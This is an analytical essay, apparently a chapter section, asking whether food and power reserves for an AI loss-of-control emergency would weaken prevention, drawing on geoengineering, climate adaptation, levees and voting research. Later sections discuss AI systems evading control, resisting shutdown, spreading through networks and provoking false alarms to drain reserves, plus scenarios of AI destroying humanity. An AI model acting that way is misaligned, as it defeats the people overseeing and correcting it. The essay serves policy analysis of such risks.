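Wagner supports research on geoengineering but expects vested interests to exploit it, and Lin (2013) explains why in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?* Power companies, oil companies and other heavy emitters would pay much of the cost of emissions cuts, so they gain if the public believes in a cheap alternative, whether or not it arrives. Politicians also gain, because pointing to a future technology is easier than imposing costs on voters, and they have little incentive to correct the public's hopes.

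Lin's best evidence comes from American think tanks. The American Enterprise Institute had financed attacks on climate science, yet one of its scholars told Congress that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere was "very likely to be" feasible and effective. The Cato Institute dismissed global warming as a "scare" and treated opposition to geoengineering as opposition to economic growth. But another scholar at the American Enterprise Institute called geoengineering a complement to emissions cuts and found it "implausible" that any national leader would present it as a safe alternative. These examples show who liked geoengineering, but they don't show that anyone weakened a rule because of it.

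Duncan McLaren, a researcher whose work SRM360 cites, has warned that the low price of geoengineering could tempt governments to do less, and that fossil fuel interests might exaggerate its promise to justify further emissions. SRM360 searched for fossil fuel money in geoengineering research and found none, although it could not trace about $1 million, under 1% of the total. This is only mildly reassuring, because an oil company can mention geoengineering in a speech without funding any research, and a company looking for an excuse may prefer the technology to stay vague. Sanborn and Sapinski (2026), in *Who Funds and Who Pays*, a critical report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, examine the very rich individuals behind the organisations that fund the field. Low (2026), in *The changing shape of climate technofixes*, argues more broadly that many people promoting speculative technologies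 are also making the climate crisis worse.

Lin's prediction that people sceptical of climate change would find geoengineering attractive doesn't fit recent American politics well. Republican-run Tennessee and Florida banned it in 2024 and 2025, and the Trump administration has dismantled federal limits on greenhouse gases without offering it as a substitute. Opponents of emissions rules evidently had enough arguments already. An extra excuse matters most to undecided politicians who need a respectable justification.

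AI companies are in a similar position. They can already argue that a competitor or a foreign rival will build a dangerous system if they don't, and this argument doesn't depend on a food reserve. A company might add that the country is now well prepared, which might reassure a hesitant legislator. The effect would be hard to detect even afterwards because, as McLaren notes, nobody can rerun history without the backup. The practical response is to make it harder for companies to use preparedness as an excuse.

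### Tying the backup to prevention

One way to do that would be to hide the backup, since people seem to take more risks only in response to safety measures they notice. Lin rejects this as contrary to democratic openness.

Lin prefers to copy insurers, who control moral hazard by attaching conditions to their policies. Countries could pledge twenty dollars for adaptation to climate change for every dollar they spend on geoengineering research. They could agree that nobody may deploy the technology until governments have adopted specified emissions measures, and define in advance what counts as an emergency. An official "mitigation advocate" could argue for emissions cuts wherever governments discuss geoengineering, and bodies with no stake in the technology could make the decisions. Bodansky and Parker, who are far less worried than Lin, also want governments to develop proposals that link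 geoengineering to emissions cuts.

A condition on deployment is the weakest of these because governments would struggle to keep to it. If a heatwave were killing millions, refusing to cool the planet because past governments had missed their targets would punish the victims. Refusing to open a food reserve because AI companies had broken the rules would be just as cruel, and everyone would know in advance that governments would open it anyway. Lin similarly warns that countries might go back on their pledges, and wants action they can verify at the start.

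For AI, then, any rule tying recovery to prevention has to take effect while the reserve is being built. The simplest is a floor, which says that money for recovery cannot reduce what the government already spends on prevention. A government that behaved like the one in the cost model would not choose a floor, but the public might well insist on one if officials were better protected than everyone else or if nobody was sure the shelter worked.

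Budgets are a crude measure of AI prevention, however, because a law requiring outside testing before release costs the state little and may matter more than a large grant. Legislators could put the testing requirement in the same bill as the money for reserves, so that the two pass or fail together.

A levy would go further by making AI developers pay for the reserves, and charging them less if independent evaluators judged their systems and security to be safer. Like an insurance premium that falls when a customer takes precautions, it would make the reserves a reason for developers to take care instead of an argument for going ahead. This depends on evaluators being able to tell safer systems from more dangerous ones, which is hard, and on the charge being large enough to influence a very rich company.

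Lin expects many countries to be wary of geoengineering and to demand emissions cuts in return for their consent. Reserves for an AI catastrophe lack this source of pressure, because a country doesn't need foreign permission to store grain. Pressure to tie those reserves to prevention would have to come from the country's own voters and legislators.

Strictly tying preparation to prevention could also leave people with neither if prevention stalled. Stores of food and medicine are useful in many disasters, and it would be unreasonable to delay them over a dispute about AI testing. The conditions should apply to spending that only an AI catastrophe would justify, such as bunkers for AI company staff or money to help the AI industry get through an emergency shutdown it caused.

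## Adapting to climate change and building flood defences

Lin proposed his conditions on geoengineering so that preparation could go ahead without weakening prevention. In the 1990s many climate campaigners took a harder line on adaptation, a much milder kind of protection, and avoided discussing it at all. Adaptation means adjusting to a changing climate, for instance with sea walls, drought-resistant crops or plans for heatwaves. It limits the harm from warming, whereas mitigation, the climate policy term for cutting emissions, prevents some of the warming.

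### The adaptation taboo

In the 1980s experts treated adaptation as an ordinary part of climate policy. Campaigners for emissions cuts then grew wary of it, fearing that a government with a plan for living with warming might do less to stop it. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore, who became US vice-president the next year, called adaptation a "kind of laziness" and an arrogant faith that people could react in time to save themselves. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2008), quotes The Economist's summary of the environmentalists' view that adapting was like putting out a fire on the Titanic, worth doing but less important than changing course.

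Pielke, Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz attacked this attitude in a 2007 article in Nature, "Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation". They compared it to religious conservatives' distaste for sex education, since both groups of critics thought that protecting people would encourage dangerous behaviour. In Arizona State University's announcement of the article, *Adaptation to global climate change is an essential response* (2007), Sarewitz said that adaptation had come to look like "a sort of selling out". The four argued that international negotiations had spent 15 years on emissions and had defined adaptation so narrowly that it meant almost nothing.

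They thought the taboo on discussing adaptation had harmed poor countries. Many people there already lived with floods and droughts that better defences would have made less deadly, with or without climate change. There is no reliable estimate of how many died for lack of those defences, and rich countries might have spent little on them even if campaigners had asked. But the governments that campaigners feared would relax were mostly those of rich countries with high emissions, while the people who went without protection mostly lived elsewhere and had emitted very little. Despite the silence about adaptation, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than a third between 1992 and 2007, though they might have risen faster if governments had felt safer.

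In 2008 Gore told The Economist, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention." He said he had changed his mind, and added that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Their need for help is not evidence against his earlier worry, since they would need it even if adaptation did weaken prevention a little.

Pielke welcomed the change but warned against paying for adaptation only as a cost of failing to cut emissions. He expected any funding tied to carbon emissions to stay small, because most of what protects people from the climate is ordinary development. The Adaptation Fund, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, drew much of its early income from a 2% share of the credits in a carbon-trading scheme, and that income shrank when the price of the credits collapsed after 2011. A levy on AI developers could fail in the same way if it were the only source of money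 for food and power reserves. The reserves would be safer with a share of the general budget, supplemented by the levy.

### Spending since the taboo ended

If adaptation crowds out emissions cuts, the effect might show up in rich countries' aid to poor ones, since donors choose between the two. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the climate finance that developed countries provided or mobilised for adaptation rose from $10.1 billion in 2016 to $32.4 billion in 2022, while the amount for cutting emissions rose from $42.2 billion to $69.9 billion. Adaptation's share grew, but money for emissions cuts also rose by about two-thirds. Donors might have given even more for emissions cuts without adaptation, and pressure to meet a pledge of $100 billion a year raised both figures.

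Adaptation is still underfunded. O'Garra and Mourato (2015), in *Are we willing to give what it takes?*, called the funding for developing countries "woefully inadequate". The United Nations Environment Programme now estimates that those countries will need more than $300 billion a year by 2035, roughly ten times what they received in 2022.

Governments that spend heavily on flood protection differ in their commitment to cutting emissions. The Netherlands spends more than €1 billion a year on flood protection and its freshwater supply, and in 2019 its parliament passed a law requiring deep emissions cuts. By 2023 Dutch emissions were about a third below their 1990 level. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis has paid for large projects to cope with flooding while avoiding the subject of climate change, and in 2024 he signed a law that removed most mentions of it from the state's energy policy.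 *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) cites research finding that conservative think tanks in the United States and Germany increasingly argued in blog posts for adapting instead of cutting emissions.

Gore feared this use of adaptation in 1992. However, Florida's sea walls probably did not cause its energy policy, since the same politicians had opposed emissions rules for years. Dutch policy also has other explanations, including European Union targets and a court ruling that ordered the government to cut emissions faster. A country's politics probably affects how its leaders use adaptation more than the reverse.

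### Experiments on talking about adaptation

Psychologists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because something protects them. They call it risk salience when thinking about protection makes the danger more vivid, which could increase support for preventing it. Several teams have tried to find out which effect is stronger.

*Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate* (Evans, Milfont and Lawrence, 2014) compared people who had answered questions about how their own area might adapt to a rising sea with people who had not. Those who had answered the questions were more willing to cut their own emissions, whatever they believed about climate change. The effect on their support for emissions cuts in general was less certain.

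Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. One version presented it as more efficient, another as a way to reduce emissions and a third as protection against drought. Political moderates who read about drought gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read the other versions, and were more supportive of subsidising the technology. But the subsidy would pay for the protection they had just read about, so their support for it is weak evidence about their support for emissions cuts. A second experiment, about air-conditioning in municipal buildings, did not reproduce the result. The researchers found no sign in either experiment that discussing adaptation reduced concern about climate change or support for mitigation.

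Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, showed 2,000 Americans an invented newspaper article about a proposed petrol tax. The control group read that failing to cut emissions could be catastrophic. The others read about what adapting might cost and supported the tax slightly more, especially when the costs were specific. In The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*, the same researchers cite a real cost, the $400–500 million Miami is spending on measures such as raising flooded streets.

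This result fits the model of optimal spending, in which a bigger loss justifies more prevention. Describing what adaptation will cost makes climate change look more expensive, whereas describing how well a sea wall works makes it look less harmful. Greenhill and colleagues tested the first kind of description. A government that published the full cost of feeding its population through an AI emergency, and admitted what its food reserve could not do, might therefore strengthen the case for regulating AI companies, but it could not count on the same response if it advertised only how many people the reserve would feed.

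### Farmers, donors and Republicans

Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, tested whether learning about adaptation weakens support for cutting emissions, using 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers. Some watched a 90-second video about how planting cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, could make their farms more resilient. Others watched one about how the same crops could reduce emissions, and a control group saw no video. Afterwards, 75% of the adaptation group supported a national agreement to cut farming emissions, compared with 66% of the emissions group and 54% of the control group. The difference between the adaptation and control groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the adaptation and emissions groups was not.

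That gap probably overstates the video's effect. On a seven-point scale, average support afterwards was 4.92 in the adaptation group and 4.47 in the control group. Before anyone saw a video, the averages were 4.8 and 4.5. That earlier difference was small enough to be chance, but it could account for around two-thirds of the later one. The main comparison also includes only the 369 farmers who answered the question about the agreement. Among farmers who had not strongly supported the agreement at the start, the video had no significant effect.

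The researchers then checked government records to see who had applied for a subsidy to plant cover crops that year. Around 16% of the farmers had, with almost no difference between the groups, although 49% had said they intended to. Applications for this subsidy are a poor test of crowding out, because cover crops serve both adaptation and mitigation. The gap between intentions and applications is a better reason to be cautious about surveys, since many people who express support for a measure will never act on it.

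*Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation* (Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,182 people in Germany each divided €10 between projects that cut emissions and projects that help Germany adapt. The researchers paid out a random tenth of the decisions. Before choosing, most participants read about heatwaves, floods and droughts, either in Germany in the current decade or worldwide up to 2100. The text presented the increase in these events as either slight or drastic.

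| What participants read | Average given to cutting emissions, out of €10 |
|---|---|
| Germany this decade, slight increase | €5.77 |
| Germany this decade, drastic increase | €5.33 |
| The world to 2100, slight increase | €5.51 |
| The world to 2100, drastic increase | €5.87 |
| No text about these risks | €5.30 |

People moved about 40 cents from emissions cuts to adaptation when the danger to Germany looked worse, and a similar amount the other way when the danger to the world looked worse. Nobody could keep the money, so the experiment shows how people divide a fixed budget, but not whether fear would make them give more to both. The fall in giving to emissions cuts also appears only in comparison with people who read the milder text. Those who read of a drastic near-term danger to Germany gave almost exactly as much to emissions cuts as those who read nothing.

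Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that visible preparations will strengthen prevention by making a danger feel real. A warehouse of emergency food makes a danger seem close and national, and the Germans who felt that kind of danger more strongly chose protection for their own country. If voters reacted similarly to a reserve for an AI catastrophe, they would worry more about AI and ask for a bigger reserve.

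Bayes and colleagues surveyed 1,516 American Republicans in December 2024 and found slightly more support for adaptation policies than for cutting emissions, at 4.41 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale. Support for adaptation was higher when the questions referred to extreme weather without attributing it to climate change, but that wording made no difference to support for emissions cuts. Everyone answered the adaptation questions before the emissions questions, so the survey cannot show whether bringing up adaptation at all changed their views on emissions cuts.

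The published version, *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation*, added a second experiment that included Democrats, who preferred emissions cuts to adaptation. Bayes and colleagues suggest that talking about extreme weather could bring Republicans into a coalition, but warn that it could also draw attention away from longer-term dangers. Similarly, a politician could win support for food and power reserves by talking only about storms and cyberattacks, but this would do nothing to persuade anyone that AI needs regulating.

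Overall, the experiments found little sign that hearing about adaptation makes people give up on emissions cuts. Any increase in support was small and often did not replicate. The experiments on geoengineering found much the same. In all of them, participants reacted to a description, and hardly any could have increased their own danger by relaxing their efforts.

### Building behind a levee

Flood defences are different because people can respond to them by moving into danger. The American geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that people largely cause flood losses by continuing to build where rivers overflow. A levee, a bank built to hold back water, keeps the land behind it dry in ordinary floods, so developers build there. When a flood comes over the top, there is far more to destroy. Geographers call this the levee effect.

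The best-known case is New Orleans, where Congress approved a large new system of levees after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965. Beatley (2009), in *Planning for Coastal Resilience*, quotes the planning scholar Raymond Burby's finding that existing buildings accounted for only 21% of the benefits used to justify the project. The other 79% were to come from new development that the levees would make possible, so growth behind the levees was part of the plan.

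According to the census, the population of Jefferson Parish, the suburban county next to New Orleans, rose from about 209,000 in 1960 to about 455,000 in 2000, and much of its new housing stood on drained marsh. New Orleans lost about 140,000 people over the same period, so the two together grew by only around 12%. Levees were one of several causes of the suburban growth, along with highways, better drainage and white families leaving the city, but much of the marsh would have been very hard to build on without levees.

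When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, levees and floodwalls failed in dozens of places and water covered about 80% of New Orleans. More than a thousand people died in Louisiana. Some of the floodwalls were poorly designed and failed before the water reached the top, so the people behind them were less protected than they thought. In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006), Burby describes a "safe development paradox", in which the federal government substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make hazardous places safer.

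A levee can still be worth building even if more houses are built behind it. Suppose a river floods 1,000 houses once every ten years, an average of 100 a year. A levee that holds back all but a once-a-century flood reduces the average to 10. If the number of houses then grows to 5,000, the average rises to 50, still half the original figure. The average exceeds 100 only if the town grows more than tenfold. But with 5,000 houses, the once-a-century flood reaches five times as many houses as before. The average is a reasonable guide to ordinary floods, because a town can rebuild, but a poor guide to a disaster from which people might never recover.

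The Netherlands is the strongest evidence that dense settlement behind flood defences can be safe. After a storm surge killed 1,836 people there in 1953, the government built defences to a far higher standard than those around New Orleans, and it has kept paying to maintain them. Millions of people live below sea level, and there has been no sea flood on that scale since. Dutch governments could build and maintain these defences because the whole country depends on them, including everyone with power over the budget.

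### Why the effect appears here

A levee makes a flood less likely, so it counts as prevention, and it weakens people's efforts to limit the damage, such as staying off low ground. Critics of AI shelters fear the reverse, that measures to limit the damage, such as shelters and food reserves, will weaken prevention. In the cost model, each kind of protection reduces the value of the other, so the levee effect is evidence for the critics' general concern, though it does not test their particular case.

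Levees produce the effect partly because the people behind them choose how much risk to take and gain from taking it. A family that moves onto drained marsh gets a cheaper house, and the developer makes a profit. A voter who relaxes about emissions gains almost nothing directly, since one person's vote or car makes no noticeable difference to the climate.

A levee is also real and visible, and it works for years. American lenders must require flood insurance on many properties in high-risk flood zones, but generally not on land behind a levee that meets the federal standard. A buyer can therefore take on the risk without thinking about floods, because the lender, following the flood map, has already treated the land as safe. An experiment that asks people how worried they are would miss most of this effect.

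This is moral hazard in the strict sense, because federal taxpayers financed most of the New Orleans flood defences and much of the rebuilding. Burby also describes a "local government paradox", in which local residents suffer most in a flood, yet their own officials give too little attention to keeping buildings out of danger. He argues that cities with comprehensive plans for hazardous land could reduce their losses.

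Pielke, who did much to defend adaptation, accepted the problem. When a reader asked how high New Orleans should build, he replied that there was good reason not to make the defences as strong as possible, because that would encourage much more development in a vulnerable place. He weighed this against the cultural reasons for protecting the city and thought the choice was political. Complacency persisted after the rebuilding. International Business Times' *Tempting Fate* quotes John Barry, a member of a regional flood authority until 2013, who found a "self-congratulatory atmosphere" in the city and said that people did not want to hear they were still at risk.

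An AI company resembles a developer on a floodplain much more than a survey participant, because it profits from the risks it chooses to take. Hospitals, banks and power companies are in a similar position when they decide how heavily to depend on AI systems. If working reserves and backup systems make that dependence look safe, these organisations may hand over more essential work and let the staff who could do it by hand leave. Losing control of AI would then cause more damage than if nobody had prepared.

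The remedy for the levee effect is to control what people build behind the levee. For AI, governments could require hospitals and power companies to keep manual procedures and rehearse working without AI, regardless of what reserves exist. They could also check any proposed recovery plan for this effect by looking at the benefits its supporters claim. If the supporters count faster deployment of AI as a benefit, just as the New Orleans levee's planners counted new housing, they expect people to take more risk because of the plan.

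### What voters reward

A politician might want to point to a reserve to deflect voters' questions about why AI companies face such weak rules. That works only if voters notice the reserve and give the politician credit for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for such credit in American counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes in the vote for the president's party with changes in federal spending on natural disasters. They counted spending before a disaster as "preparedness" and spending afterwards as relief. Preparedness included flood control, so the category also contains some prevention.

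Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by roughly 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had no significant effect on votes, even when projects began and ended within one presidential term. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in the next four years and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

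Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for ruined crops, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris. A national food reserve is like the debris grants, because individuals get nothing directly from it until they need the food.

Voters may not know about the spending. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans whether the government should prioritise spending before disasters or relief afterwards, and 69% chose spending before disasters, while 20% chose relief. Most of them kept their preference after reading arguments for the other side, and they favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more in advance. Ballot measures to pay for such work passed about as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that relief wins more votes because it follows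 a disaster that is already in the news. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) adds that Healy and Malhotra inferred voters' preferences from how they voted, without asking them.

These findings are compatible, because people can want something and still fail to notice who provides it. Surveys probably overstate support for preparation, since few people will tell an interviewer that they would rather clean up than prepare. Politicians seem to underestimate it. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Like the policymakers in the geoengineering game, they may hold back useful preparations because they have misjudged the public.

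A reserve would therefore give a politician little excuse for not backing stricter rules for AI companies unless the politician publicised it, which most officials do not usually do. A minister could still do so, and the surveys suggest that many voters would approve of the reserve once they heard about it. But nobody has asked voters whether they would accept a reserve in place of stricter rules, and those who approve of a reserve may still want the rules. The excuse might work better on legislators, who vote on the rules and already know that the reserve exists.

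The voting record suggests that politicians face a stronger temptation to neglect both prevention and preparation and then take credit for relief. Presidents have benefited from this after hurricanes, when the rest of the country could send money and supplies. After a loss of control over AI, there might be no unaffected region to send them, and the government might not be able to pay anyone.

Money for preparing can also disappear when a new danger dominates the news. Federal spending on preparing for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 one. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Spending on firefighters, most of it related to terrorism, rose by more than spending on preparing for natural disasters fell. A reserve justified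 only by the risk of an AI catastrophe could lose its budget just as quickly, or take money from flood control.

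## Plans for recovering from loss of control over AI

A politician who wanted to build reserves against an AI catastrophe could already draw on several published plans for dealing with loss of control. Most focus on detecting the danger and stopping the system, and contain little about how people would live in the meantime.

### What the plans cover

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied what governments and AI companies would need to detect and contain a system that had escaped human oversight. They found that the two groups had no common way of analysing the danger and disagreed about the best warning signs, and that no one had set a clear threshold for an emergency response. They recommended regular exercises at AI companies, safeguards for whistleblowers and possibly a legal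 duty to report incidents. Their main recommendations do not cover food, power or medicine for the public.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to settle the definition of loss of control by classifying events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does limited damage, "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as extinction. Reserves are useful mainly in the bounded cases. Most of the playbook concerns where companies deploy AI systems and what they allow those systems to do, but it also calls for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans". Stix and colleagues think such plans will still be needed even if researchers learn to make AI systems do what people intend, because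 a system can still malfunction.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Guidelines issued that September tell companies offering generative AI how to handle an emergency, from prevention through to "recovery and reconstruction". But Zhang and colleagues write that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Although their title refers to preparedness, this proposal is a form of prevention. They compare it to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes.

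Western laws also focus on prevention and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days when an incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. These rules could give a government early warning of an emergency, but they do not help people get through it.

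The word "resilience" can hide this gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as an extra layer of defence and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". One of its examples, checking orders for synthetic DNA, is prevention, because it makes a biological attack less likely. Gruetzemacher also uses the word for both security engineering that keeps control recoverable, such as robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and the ability to live through an emergency shutdown, which depends on food, medicine and power. On surviving a shutdown, he said in May 2026 that no state had acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe, though several countries, including China and Switzerland, hold large stocks of ordinary food.

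Under such a scheme, the public could see the reserve without knowing about the shutdown plan it supports. Gruetzemacher expects the most drastic shutdowns to need national security authorisation, which usually means secrecy, while warehouses and backup generators are hard to hide. Voters could therefore conclude that the government had given up on stopping the AI. The government could correct this by explaining that it keeps the reserve so that it can turn AI systems off.

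### How reserves could make a shutdown easier to order

Gruetzemacher's main argument for reserves, as mentioned earlier, is that leaders will order a drastic shutdown more readily if its side effects are bearable. A simple rule makes the argument exact. Let q be the chance that control is really lost, H the harm that a shutdown would avoid if it is, and C the cost of shutting down. The government should shut down if

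q·H > C

Suppose a shutdown would prevent 1000 units of harm if control is lost, but would itself cause 200. The government should then order one only when it thinks the chance that control is lost is above 20%. If reserves cut the harm from a shutdown to 50, the required chance falls to 5%. When a system is spreading through networks, a government may need days to gather enough evidence to raise its estimate from 5% to 20%, and by then a shutdown might no longer work.

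H has to allow for the chance that the shutdown fails. If the shutdown would work only half the time, H is 500 and the required chance doubles, to 10% with reserves and 40% without them. A shutdown plan that works is therefore still needed even with reserves.

Gruetzemacher suggests a slightly different threshold. He would order a given level of shutdown when the damage from the AI reaches roughly the damage the shutdown would do. If he means damage already done, a government would act too late against a system whose harm was growing quickly. If he means expected damage, the threshold is close to the rule above.

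He also limits his claim about leaders to cases where an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market, so that stopping the systems doesn't depend on a leader's courage. Reserves could still help, because they would reduce the damage from tripping a breaker, and engineers could then set it to trip sooner.

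Gruetzemacher adds that a believable threat of shutdown could deter a system from trying to take control. The system would have to know about the reserves, which is a reason to build them openly. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people could deter systems far more powerful than themselves. Deterrence also depends on the system weighing its chances as Gruetzemacher imagines. The effect on human leaders is a stronger reason to build reserves.

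### False alarms

Easier shutdowns would mean more false alarms. Suppose a government faces twelve alarms over a long period. In two, the evidence is strong and there is a 50% chance that control is really lost. In the other ten, the chance is 10%. On average, one strong alarm and one weak alarm are real. The table follows the rule above, with H at 1000, and leaves out the cost of building the reserves.

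| | No reserves | Good reserves | Reserves that leaders overrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a shutdown, as leaders judge it | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| True cost of a shutdown | 200 | 200 cut to 50 | 200 |
| Shutdowns ordered | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| False alarms among them | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost of shutdowns | 400 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Harm from a real loss of control that leaders ignored | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
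| Overall cost | 1,400 | 600 | 2,400 |

With good reserves, the country has ten false alarms instead of one and spends more on shutdowns in total, even though each costs a quarter as much. It is still much better off, because it no longer ignores a real emergency. The country with overrated reserves would have done better with none, because its leaders order shutdowns on weak evidence and then discover that the reserves are inadequate.

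The example leaves out some harms of a false alarm. Each shutdown uses up supplies, and if another alarm comes before the government has replaced them, the cost of a shutdown is back near 200 and the chance required to justify one is back near 20%. A hostile system could provoke false alarms to use up the supplies. People would also stop cooperating. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead officials to "cry wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, making the whole danger seem speculative. After several unnecessary blackouts, a president might find that nobody obeyed a shutdown order in a real emergency.

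A government can reduce these costs without raising its threshold by starting with a short shutdown of a few data centres and extending it only if the evidence grows stronger. Regular exercises would also show whether a shutdown costs 50 or 200 before anybody has to rely on the figure.

### When the gain outweighs the loss of urgency

Reserves could still do harm if they made governments and companies less careful about preventing a loss of control. In the example, good reserves cut the overall cost from 1,400 to 600. If weaker prevention increased real and false alarms by the same proportion, the country would be worse off only if alarms became more than 2.3 times as common.

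That margin shrinks if some disasters give no warning. Suppose the same period also includes, on average, one loss of control that no shutdown can stop, which adds 1,000 to both totals. The totals become 2,400 without reserves and 1,600 with them, so the reserves do net harm if weaker prevention makes all these events more than 1.5 times as common. In the earlier cost model, cutting prevention by only about 18% raises the chance of catastrophe that much.

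The evidence cannot rule out a cut of that size. The geoengineering experiments could have missed the loss of a fifth of donors, and the 1% estimate for nuclear winter foods depended on a rough guess. The strength of Gruetzemacher's argument therefore depends largely on how many losses of control would give a warning in time. If most would, reserves are worth having even if prevention weakens noticeably, but if most would not, a small loss of urgency could cancel their benefit.

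### The doomed climber

The closest argument to the complacency worry in the AI safety literature comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher before she fell, and she would break her neck instead of an ankle.

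Cappelen and colleagues describe an argument that AI safety measures make things worse on average. It assumes that a serious failure, such as one that kills 10,000 people, is certain to happen eventually. It also assumes that the first failure is likely to be worse the more powerful AI systems are when it happens, and that safety measures postpone it until the systems are more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, and think safety researchers should say which assumption they reject.

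One reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, so that the climber reaches the top. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment and must be nearly perfect, while causing harm takes no precision. Others have argued that a bigger first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, although they concede they have no decisive argument against the hope that one bad fall would end climbing for good. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety a climb to armageddon* objected that campaigners mainly ask for a pause in AI development. The argument does not apply to a pause, because a pause would stop the climber from going any higher.

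Shelters and food reserves resemble the cushions and nets that Cappelen and colleagues discuss as mitigation, meaning ways to reduce the damage once a failure happens. They have "no quarrel with ordinary mitigation efforts" unless these encourage companies to develop more powerful AI faster. They doubt that mitigation could do much against a final catastrophe, since nobody can bring back the dead.

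Their exception is the worry about complacency, and some invented numbers illustrate how much it matters. Suppose the harm from a fall is proportional to its height and the cushion halves that harm. The cushion then does net harm only if it tempts the climber to go more than twice as high. If harm grows with the square of the height, climbing about 41% higher is enough. Critics who think the damage from AI will rise steeply as systems improve therefore need to show only a modest effect on developers. Above some height the cushion is useless, and a climber who does not know that height may trust it too much.

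Cappelen and colleagues also argue that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable, which increases average harm when later failures do disproportionately more damage. If a climber is sure to fall from 10 feet and harm is the square of the height, the harm is 100. If she is equally likely to fall from 5 feet or 15, her average height is the same but the average harm is 125. They do not explain why mitigation would make the timing less predictable, and it is hard to see how storing grain would do so.

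One of their own examples supports the case for reserves. They imagine fixing handles to the cliff, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she falls. They accept that this could be a great idea even if she climbs higher. Reserves that let a government shut systems down early would work in much the same way, because the shutdown could stop a failure before it became a catastrophe.

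### Accidents as warnings

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that preventing small accidents may prevent a ban on dangerous AI. They describe four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people might ban the research that would make it that powerful. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. They consider an accident one of the most plausible routes to a ban, since governments otherwise disagree about the danger and each fears falling behind.

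They illustrate the problem with a story in which a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed and research continues. By 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They want some safety work to go into "accident leveraging", which means being ready to turn an accident or a near miss into a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

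Historical evidence that accidents lead people to abandon a technology is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended passenger airship travel, and the accident at Three Mile Island helped stall American nuclear reactor construction, though it hurt nobody. But cars kill over a million people a year and have not been banned. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and nobody can dismiss it as a fault that engineers could easily fix.

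Most of this argument does not apply to food reserves and shelters, because they would not hide an accident. If an AI system attacked a power grid, the public would find out whether or not the country had stored food. But reserves could make an accident less deadly and therefore less shocking, and a blackout that killed a hundred people would create less pressure for a ban than one that killed a hundred thousand.

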